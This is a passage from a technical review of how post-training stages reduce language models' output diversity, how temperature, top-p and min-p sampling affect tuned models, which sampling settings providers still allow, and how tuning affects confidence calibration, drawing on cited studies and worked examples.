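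This fits the point that training over whole answers favours opening words with few likely continuations, but it isn't strong evidence. The small model supplied words exactly where the large one was least certain, so the design itself may account for some of the drop. The test also shows only that a few words are enough to narrow a base model's output, not that tuning works that way. A tuned model's distribution after "Sure" could differ from the base model's.

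### Which stage narrows the model

Most developers release only a base model and a final model, so few studies can measure the stages separately. Yang and colleagues used OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the intermediate checkpoints. On story writing, SFT reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's branching factor by 42.3 percent, and DPO reduced it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO caused the larger reduction, 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for SFT.

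Yang and colleagues also measured checkpoints from an open RLHF project, which trained several versions from one SFT model. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, the classic reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, each lowered it further to 2.17, so SFT accounted for about 90 percent of the total drop. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers, lowered the branching factor less than ordinary DPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh answers expose the model to options that a fixed dataset leaves out. These figures come from only 11 story plots, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

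In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran a much broader study on Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt they sampled 16 answers at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Their main measure was the average distance in meaning between answers, again calculated from sentence vectors.

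The checkpoints belong to three lines of training from the same base model. The Think line produces a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly, and its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and applied RLVR directly to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text before measuring, so the results cover only final answers.

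| Models and tasks | Measure | SFT | Preference fine-tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B, summaries (Kirk and colleagues) | Distance in meaning | not compared with base | RLHF: 0.45 to 0.06 | none |
| OLMo-2 7B, stories (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | −42.3% | DPO: −20.5% | not measured |
| OLMo-2 13B, stories (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | −14.9% | DPO: −25.6% | not measured |
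| Open RLHF project, stories (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | 4.05 to 2.35 | DPO or PPO: 2.35 to 2.17 | none |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | Distance in meaning, in % of base | −62 | DPO: −4 | +4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | Distance in meaning, in % of base | −38 | DPO: −23 | −5 |

The finished Think and Instruct models kept 38 and 34 percent of the base model's variety, while the RL-Zero models kept 93 percent on average. No single stage always causes most of the loss. Preference fine-tuning nearly eliminated variety in OPT's summaries but hardly changed it in the Think line. Some of this difference may come from how variety was measured, since *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the variety of next tokens and the variety of whole outputs differently.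 But the two Olmo 3 lines differ even when the measure and the sequence of training algorithms are the same.

### Why the training data matter

SFT trains a model to match its examples, so if they come from two similar teachers, the model's answers vary little and DPO has little variety left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues argue that when a model's answers already cluster together, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are both close to its usual output, so the training signal is small. Examples from many sources leave more variety after SFT, so DPO can remove much more.

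The Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had only 38 percent of the base model's variety left. Training on the broader data raised this to 62 percent. SFT had first removed variety and then restored some of it, which is the most telling evidence that the algorithm alone can't determine the result. DPO's effect also varies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the variety of the Instruct model's answers from 0.105 to 0.141, and RLVR then cut it to 0.078.

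The Olmo 3 comparison isn't a controlled test of data, because the two lines differ in more than the number of sources. They also differ in whether the examples contain reasoning, whether they include calls to software tools, and which model SFT began from. Karouzos and colleagues write that data composition "co-varies" with the loss and call for direct experiments. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) comes closer to one. It reports that Qwen3 models given diverse examples for SFT generalised better after the same reinforcement learning than those given examples similar to one another. This comparison isolates the choice of data, but it measures performance after RLVR rather than the variety that survives preference fine-tuning.

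Training data may also affect when variety is lost more than how much is lost. Both Olmo 3 lines finished with about a third of the base model's variety, but lost the rest at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues infer that there is a floor that better data won't raise, and that developers would have to change the training objective instead. Two lines are too few to establish a floor, especially since one started from an early checkpoint of the other.

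The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety partly because training changed them less. On GSM8K, they answered between 50 and 61 percent of problems correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the Think model. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected if nothing had changed. Their training rewarded performance on mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, but not good stories. This result is therefore weak evidence of what RLHF would do to a base model without SFT.

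Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the loss of variety. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the Think models had to answer at once. Accuracy dropped sharply on hard tasks, by 32 percent on geometry problems for example, while variety barely changed on most tasks. But without reasoning, the finished Think model's summaries became twice as varied for Reddit posts (from 0.161 to 0.323) and more than twice as varied for CNN and Daily Mail articles (from 0.091 to 0.220). Some of the extra variety probably consists of bad summaries, because the quality of the news summaries fell by about half. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is built into the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning never brings variety back, but their summary results contradict the second claim.

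### How much of the loss is lost mistakes

Bad answers add variety, so a model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied even if it keeps every good answer it had. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can separate this harmless loss from a loss of variety among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of all 16 answers to a prompt, then of the correct ones only. If tuning lowered the first figure by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, for example, 60 percent of the loss would come from narrowing among correct answers.

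| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions, such as a word limit) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

This pattern makes sense because an instruction such as a word limit allows very different answers, so training can remove a lot of legitimate variety. For a short program with a fixed purpose, most of the differences between a base model's attempts are errors. But the low figures for code depend on the measure, because sentence vectors capture differences between programs poorly. On a measure of program structure where 1 means the programs have nothing in common, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions scored only 0.53. Models without SFT and DPO scored 0.89, but on MBPP, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

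The split may also underestimate how much variety is lost. It counts a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, which a base model does mostly on easier prompts. If easier prompts also allow fewer different solutions, the method underestimates how varied the base model's correct answers were to begin with.

Evidence from RLVR also suggests that removing mistakes explains only part of the lost variety. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers a model gave during training to questions it had not yet solved. The trained model gave fewer different answers than the base model, even though every answer to these questions was wrong and so no correct answer could be crowding out the others. The paper's explanation is that the model's concentration on fewer answers to solved questions carries over to unsolved ones. This matches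 the earlier finding that an update on one text also affects unrelated texts. This kind of loss is more troubling than the removal of mistakes, because a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer is less likely to find the right one.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models are more varied than base or SFT models, which seems to contradict most of these results. However, they counted only variety among outputs that were good enough to use. For each of 108 open-ended programming tasks, each model received a description of some input data and wrote 32 programs that could do anything with it. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on every input, even if their code differed.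 For 100 story prompts, a GPT model judged quality and similarity.

The two views are compatible. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, of which 9 do different things, and a preference-tuned model writes 24 valid ones, of which 15 do different things. The tuned model has produced more distinct, working programs, but the distinct share of its valid programs is 63 percent, down from 90. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models, and their overall advantage came from having more valid programs.

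For code, this gain over SFT was large and statistically significant in the Tülu 3 models that had gone through both DPO and a final stage of RLVR, but not significant in models that had stopped at DPO. For stories, both groups improved. The standard for valid code was also low, since a program that runs counts even if it is useless. One version of the score treats a working and a broken program as completely different, so a model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score about 0.52, while one that wrote 32 identical working programs would score 0.

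For someone who wants a batch of usable story ideas, the relevant figure is the number of distinct good ones, and a tuned model will often supply more of them. Duplicates matter more to someone who wants to know the range of good answers a model can give, or who plans to draw thousands of samples, because they become more common as the easy gains from producing more valid answers run out.

### More varied words, less varied meaning

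In the Olmo 3 models, distance in meaning fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, averaged over all tasks, while variety of wording stayed stable or rose. On story prompts, the Think model's score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Shypula and colleagues also found that preference fine-tuning made the wording of creative writing more varied and, when they left quality out of the score, its themes and ideas less varied. For code, they found that the wording became less varied too.

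Sixteen stories can all be about a lonely lighthouse keeper who finds a letter and still get a high count of distinct phrases, because each uses different words. The count also falls when a story repeats itself. Base models tend to loop, particularly at temperatures below 1, so sixteen of their stories can score low even if the plots are quite different. Part of the increase from 0.23 to 0.80 may therefore mean only that the tuned model stopped looping. Tuning also doesn't always make wording more varied. In Kirk and colleagues' summaries, RLHF reduced variety in both wording and meaning.

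The branching factor falls between these measures. It counts two synonyms as two options, even though they mean the same thing. It would also be close to 1 for a model that wrote one story 99 percent of the time and a completely different one otherwise. Yang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the branching factor and variety of wording.

Sentence vectors, which are used to measure differences in meaning, can also pick up a shared tone or format, so Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether answers to the same prompt contradicted one another. They used a score where values above 1 mean more contradiction than agreement. Stories from the Think model scored 1.12 and those from the Instruct model 1.02, so the plots still differed even though the vectors had moved close together. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, the distance in meaning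 between the Think model's answers had fallen by 78 percent. Those answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. The score can't distinguish a model that presents several defensible views from one that is inconsistent.

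## What temperature and top-p still do in a tuned model

People who find a tuned model repetitive often try raising the temperature. Whether this helps depends on how the model spreads probability across possible tokens at each step.

### One token by hand

Suppose a base model gives four plausible next tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the first token to 0.53 and cuts the last to 0.03. Raising the temperature to 2 takes square roots before rescaling, which gives 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16.

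Now suppose that tuning changes the four probabilities to 0.995, 0.003, 0.0015 and 0.0005. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the first token, as would any p up to 0.995. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that token's probability from 0.995 to 0.99999, a change too small to notice at a single step but one that adds up over a long answer. Over 200 such steps, the chance that the model picks the most likely token every time is 37 percent at T = 1 and 99.8 percent at T = 0.5.

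Raising the temperature makes the rest of the vocabulary more likely to be sampled. If the example also includes 50,000 unsuitable tokens, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, their combined probability is about 0.05 percent at T = 1. The last column of the table shows results with top-p applied after temperature, as in most programs.

| T | Most likely token | Other three plausible tokens | Tail | Tokens kept by top-p 0.9 |
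|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.45% | 0.50% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 1.2 | 97.56% | 1.38% | 1.06% | 1 |
| 1.4 | 88.7% | 2.7% | 8.6% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 78.5% | 3.2% | 18.3% | about 22,700 |
| 2 | 16.3% | 1.9% | 81.8% | about 43,900 |

Raising the temperature does very little over a range and then breaks the text. The three plausible alternatives together never get more than about 3.4 percent of the draws, a peak they reach near T = 1.6, where almost a third of the draws already come from the tail. The safe range is narrower than the table suggests because errors accumulate. If 1 percent of draws at every step came from the tail, 87 percent of 200-token answers would contain at least one unsuitable token.

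Top-p fails just as abruptly. Once the four plausible tokens have a combined probability below 90 percent, top-p has to add thousands of tail tokens, each with a probability of a few millionths, to reach that threshold. In llama.cpp, top-p runs before temperature and keeps only one token, so this step is safe at any temperature.

### Accuracy on exam questions

Real models have both open and nearly certain steps, so the overall effect has to be measured. Yang and colleagues tested it on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They gave each model five worked examples, let it reason before answering, and tried two temperatures with two top-p values. A top-p of 1 means no cut. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

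| Model | T 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T 0.6, top-p 1 | T 1, top-p 0.9 | T 1, top-p 1 | Largest relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |

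At both sizes, the tuned model lost less than its base model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost 2.6 points, about as much as the uncertainty reported for each of its scores, while its base model lost 14.5 points. Yang and colleagues write that tuned models typically lose under 10 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of only three tuned models tested, lost 19.8 percent, slightly more than the untuned 70B model.

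The branching factor, the effective number of next tokens, doesn't explain the pattern either. It was 1.23 for the distilled model and 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, yet the distilled model lost three times as large a share of its accuracy. A model that is strong in the subject can probably tolerate more random draws, whatever its branching factor.

Low temperature and top-p also partly substitute for each other. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing top-p lowered the score by 1.5 points and raising the temperature lowered it by 5.5, but doing both lowered it by 12.5. At T = 0.6 the tail of unlikely tokens is already small, so top-p has little to remove, but at T = 1 only top-p limits the tail.

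This test can't show whether a higher temperature makes a tuned model's output more varied. Its highest setting is T = 1 with no truncation, which samples from the model's own distribution. It also scores only the final choice among the options, so the reasoning could vary a great deal without affecting the result.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varied between repeated draws at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9. With one answer per question, the standard deviation was 16.4 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 27.8 for its base model. With a majority vote among 16 answers, it fell to 5.1 and 9.2. The 8B instruct and base models differed less, at 31.5 and 36.4 points with one answer and 12.9 and 14.1 with 16. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning varied least at each size.

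The two 70B models were about equally accurate at these settings, so the tuned model's steadiness doesn't come from knowing more answers. It probably gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong every time. Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes in nearly every sample, which fits Yang and colleagues' observation that extra votes add little once the branching factor is low.

They also recommend starting parallel samples early in an answer, while the branching factor is still high. Their evidence is that accuracy dropped sharply when they cut the distilled 8B model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and sampled a new continuation. This result is puzzling because, if the opening and continuation come from the same model at the same settings, the combined answer has the same distribution as an ordinary sample, so the average accuracy shouldn't change. Something else must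 have differed, perhaps the choice of answers to cut. The advice to branch early may still be good, but this experiment is weak support for it.

### Exact probabilities for random numbers

Exam questions have a right answer, so concentration on it is desirable. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer between 1 and N, a task where concentration is clearly a fault. Earlier researchers had sampled answers, often about 100 per setting, and counted them. Ansari instead computed each integer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there. Without the stopping probability, the total for "1" would include longer answers that begin with it, such as "17". This method has no sampling error, but it leaves out unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens.

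Ansari measures concentration as the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|. This is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. With 30 numbers, it ranges from 0 to 0.967.

The study covers 15 pairs of base and tuned models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, and the tuned model was less uniform in every pair. The change was smallest in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and largest in Google's gemma-3-4b, from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum. The tuned gemma gave the number 17 a probability of 99.96 percent. If the other 29 numbers shared the rest evenly and each number were a single token, the model would still answer 17 nine times in ten at T = 2.

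Tuning also changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. In the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the most likely number was 17, with a probability of 17.8 percent. In the tuned version, 17 fell to 0.04 percent and 15 rose to 99.3 percent. Tuned models also produced far fewer round numbers than base models. With a range of 1 to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of ten 92 percent of the share they would have if all numbers were equally likely, while the typical tuned model gave them almost none.

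This is direct evidence that tuning isn't just equivalent to lowering the temperature, since a lower temperature would have made the base model's most likely outputs even more likely. Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the base models were given two worked examples and the tuned models were given a chat request. The study also compares base models only with finished ones, so it can't separate the effect of preference fine-tuning from that of SFT.

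Ansari then tested whether top-p caused the concentration. At T = 1, top-p at 0.95 increased the distance from uniform by a median of only 0.035, so nearly all of the concentration was in the models' own probabilities. However, the effect was partly guaranteed to be small, because removing a share of the probability and rescaling the rest moves a distribution by exactly that share. Top-p at 0.95 can therefore shift a choice of one token by at most 0.05.

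Top-p had a much larger effect in one case, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B at T = 0.7. It reduced the numbers the model could give from all 30 to five, and raised the probability of the most likely number, 15, from 57.9 to 79.9 percent. This is probably because the model usually began with a word such as "Sure", which left bare-number answers with only about 15 percent of the total probability. Most individual numbers were therefore in the small remainder that top-p removes.

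The same model kept 11 numbers on a second computer that used a different number format. Rounding had pushed some numbers just above or below the cutoff. At T = 1, both computers kept 21.

Rounding also limits how repeatable output is at low temperatures. Across all the models run on both computers, the two machines produced the same most likely number in 97.8 percent of cases at T = 0.8 but only 93.2 percent at T = 0.1. With greedy decoding, their results matched in 117 of 125 cases. When two numbers are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and a low temperature then gives that number nearly all the probability.

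### Does tuning make temperature useless?

Temperature can still matter when the branching factor is low, because the branching factor is an average over steps that differ greatly. Yang and colleagues' claim that a low branching factor "effectively nullifies the impact of sampling method choices" is therefore too strong. For example, a model would have a branching factor of 1.2 if one step in seven had four possible tokens, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other six steps had no alternatives. A 200-token answer would then contain about 29 steps with more than one option, and temperature would have its full effect at each.

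The measurements also show that temperature still affects some tuned models. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 raised the probability of Qwen3-0.6B's most likely number from 36 to 58 percent. In Yang and colleagues' own test, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 5.5 points, even with top-p at 0.9.

The evidence better supports the claim that raising and lowering the temperature have different effects. Lowering it still makes a tuned model more predictable wherever more than one token has substantial probability. Raising it is a poor way to recover the variety that tuning removed, because at the steps where probability is most concentrated, unsuitable tokens gain probability faster than good alternatives do. A cutoff rule such as top-p would solve this if it could remove only the unsuitable tokens.

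### Why a cutoff can't pick out the good rare tokens

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why it usually can't. They call a token valid if it can still lead to an acceptable answer, and describe two properties a token distribution should have. It has order calibration if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it. Neither is calibration in the usual sense of a match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

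Top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the tokens ranked above a cutoff and drop the rest. They differ only in where they set the cutoff. If an invalid token ranks above a valid one, no cutoff, even one that adapts to the context, can keep the valid token without also keeping the invalid one.

To find out how often this happens, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced a model to use a particular next token, let it finish the text by greedy decoding and had another model grade the result. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B was writing a short story that began with "In". The token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", and the story scored 7 out of 10. The token ranked 507th led to "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt" and a story that scored 10, while the token ranked 508th, a Chinese word, led to a score of 5. The token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", began another story that scored 10. A cutoff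 low enough to allow "Darth" would also allow thousands of bad tokens.

The trade-off is between precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid answers that remain reachable after the cut. Small losses compound over a long text. Suppose that at each of 50 steps, any cut with a precision of at least 99 percent loses 20 percent of the valid answers still reachable, and that the program picks each kept token with equal probability. For the whole text to be valid 95 percent of the time, precision can fall below 99 percent at no more than five steps, since 0.99⁶ is already below 0.95. The other 45 steps each lose at least 20 percent, which leaves at most 0.8⁴⁵ of the valid answers, or about one in 23,000.

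Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the reachable share shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps. The proof doesn't establish how common these steps are. In their experiments on open-ended prompts, even the best possible cut involved a trade-off between precision and recall. The trade-off grew worse from the first token they varied to the third and was only slightly better in larger models.

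The grading probably exaggerates the problem. A text counted as valid only if it scored at least 9 out of 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality, so a surreal story beginning "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" failed with an 8. The grader also matched human judgements only 81 percent of the time. Errors at that rate would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even in a perfectly ordered list.

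A separate test gives better evidence that the lost tokens matter. For the first two tokens, the researchers sampled only from those they had already identified as valid, then let the model continue normally. The average distance in meaning between texts was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, the best ordinary rule, at the settings that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80 percent of texts valid. The spread around both averages was large, about 0.15, but the intervention covered only two tokens.

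Poor shape calibration limits variety even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. In the models the researchers examined, probability fell roughly geometrically among the top tokens, so each was a constant fraction as likely as the one above it. If ten valid digits top the ranking at some step, keeping the invalid tokens to 1 percent of the probability requires each token to be about 63 percent as likely as the one before. Among valid draws, the first digit then comes up 37 percent of the time and the last 0.6 percent. The effective number of choices, measured as the exponential of the entropy, is 5.6, compared with ten if the digits were equally likely.

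Over ten digits, the effective number of strings is 0.3 percent of the number possible, and nearly 10 percent of the strings still contain an invalid token. Raising the temperature evens out the digits' probabilities but makes invalid tokens more likely, while lowering it does the reverse. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, under this geometric assumption, the loss of variety grows exponentially with the number of steps that offer a choice. As the required validity approaches 100 percent, each such step cuts the upper limit on variety by at least half.

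Tasks with a known set of valid answers show whether the problem is the model's ranking of tokens or the number of tokens the cutoff keeps. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state and used a cutoff rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. Keeping that many of the top-ranked tokens gave perfect validity and variety, so the ranking was fine in this task and a cutoff of the right size was enough. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because none of them could determine that size. When models had to produce random digits whose sum stayed below a limit, even the rule that was given the right number failed, because a digit's validity depended on the other digits and the models didn't rank the valid ones first.

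So the claim that no cutoff can recover the lost variety holds only for some tasks. The study also does not establish which training stage causes the two problems. Ansari's results suggest that tuning causes much of the poor shape calibration, at least for random numbers, where several base models produced nearly uniform distributions. There is no comparable evidence that tuning causes poor order calibration.

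### The dispute over min-p

Min-p is meant to make high temperatures usable by dropping every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's probability. It works well in the worked example, where 98.8 percent of draws at T = 3 come from the tail if nothing is cut. Min-p with a base value of 0.05 keeps exactly the four plausible tokens, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.06. It works here because there is a wide gap in probability between the plausible tokens and the tail, but it can't help when good and bad tokens are mixed in the ranking.

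Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p, concluded that it consistently beats existing methods in quality and diversity and that people clearly prefer its output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. They found that the original paper left out a third of the human evaluation scores, those for plain sampling, which excludes no tokens. The paper also pooled all conditions into one statistical test, including some with top-p set to 0.1, which often leaves only one token to choose from.

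Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared min-p with both plain sampling and top-p, on quality and on diversity, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of these 12 tests. Because running many tests produces some significant results by chance, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold. After the correction, only min-p's higher quality than plain sampling at T = 3 remained significant.

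One would expect min-p to help in that comparison, since plain sampling at T = 3 does not exclude unlikely tokens. The comparison with top-p was less informative about high temperatures, because the program applied temperature after truncation, so top-p removed the tail before temperature flattened the distribution.

Nguyen's team then ran a second human study, in which they applied temperature before truncation and used new top-p settings. Min-p led in some conditions at T = 2 and T = 3, but its own quality and diversity scores were higher at lower temperatures, so someone who wanted the best stories would have had no reason to choose the conditions where it led.

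Schaeffer and colleagues also tested four sampling methods on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, using nine models in both base and tuned versions and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Trying more settings for a method can make it look better, so they compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher for two of 12 models.

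The criticism convincingly undermines the claim that min-p is generally superior. It doesn't show that min-p is useless, and GSM8K can't measure variety because each problem has one right answer. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, with each method at its best settings, min-p had a distance in meaning of 0.29, compared with 0.33 for top-k and 0.25 for top-p, and the spreads overlapped heavily. Min-p reduces the damage from high temperatures, but there is little evidence that a high temperature with min-p gives better results than an ordinary temperature without it.

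### What developers still let users set

Many commercial models no longer accept these settings, and newer releases have kept the restriction. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three.

Even the older Claude models did not allow temperatures above 1. AWS's *Request and Response* page, which documents Claude on Amazon's cloud service, gives a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1. Users could therefore lower the temperature to make Claude's output more predictable than its own distribution, but could not raise it to make the output less predictable.

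Whether OpenAI lets users change the sampling settings depends on the model. According to an error message a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a GPT-5 model accepted only the default temperature of 1. The table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists the settings as available for GPT-5.2 only when reasoning is turned off. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can also run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. If OpenAI has kept the same rule, users can't change the temperature on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

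The main control that Anthropic offers for Claude Fable 5.2 is an effort setting, which determines how deeply the model reasons before it answers. This setting can't substitute for temperature because it doesn't control how the program draws tokens. The model also rejects requests in which the developer writes the opening words of its answer. This removes another way to change the distribution, one that could be powerful because a few opening words can greatly narrow what follows.

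Users lose little without temperatures above 1 if those settings mostly add unsuitable tokens. Losing low temperatures may matter more. Someone replying in the GPT-5 thread points out that they are useful for classification and code, where a developer wants the model's top choice. For tasks that need a random choice, Ansari recommends making it with a random-number generator and passing the result to the model, which works whether or not the model's provider allows any sampling settings.

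## Calibration after tuning, and temperature as a repair

Temperature can also adjust a model's reported confidence without any sampling. A program divides the model's scores for the possible answers by T, converts the results to probabilities, and reports the top answer's probability as the model's confidence. This changes the confidence but not which answer ranks first. Tuned models tend to be overconfident, and a T above 1 can correct much of this.

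### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be correct. This is the usual meaning of calibration, and it is unrelated to the order and shape calibration of token rankings.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number. An evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

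ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Studies commonly use ten bins. This example has 100 answers in three.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10 (50%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 30 | 75% | 18 (60%) | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 50 | 96% | 40 (80%) | 16 points | 8.0 |

The ECE is 12.5 points, or 0.125. No bin is underconfident, so the ECE equals the average confidence (80.5 percent) minus the accuracy (68 percent). Likewise, a model that is always completely certain has an ECE equal to its error rate.

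A low ECE doesn't mean that a model's confidence is useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives each of four options 25 percent on every question, and is right a quarter of the time, has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Where the confidence comes from

On a multiple-choice question, a program can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, usually rescaling them to sum to 1. This takes one run of the model, but it needs access to the probabilities and a question that one token can answer.

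For free-form questions, a program can sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris in one wording or another, the confidence in Paris is 70 percent.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "high". This works with any chatbot, but training shapes the reply as it does any other generated text. In a hybrid method called P(True), the user asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probability of the token for "true".

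### From one RLHF model to six current pairs

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Versions trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5, which divides the models' scores by 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, this adjustment lowers a confidence of 99 percent to 86 percent.

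They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort a model's probabilities in ways that no temperature could repair. Their explanation was that reinforcement learning tends to collapse predictions toward whatever earns the most reward.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed the same loss of calibration in 2023. Not every preference-tuned model has the problem, though. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls it universal, but the paper's experiments left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because that model's calibration was decent.

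A model's confidence can also be close to its accuracy in subjects where it is strong. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical licensing questions, a group of GPT-4 answers with an average probability of 0.96 was right 93 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability were right only 55 percent of the time.

The most careful recent comparison is *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in chat format, so the format might have caused the problem. The paper therefore tests each tuned model on MMLU exam questions both with and without its chat template, the layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The last column of the table gives each tuned model's error rate, which is the ECE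 it would have if it were always certain.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

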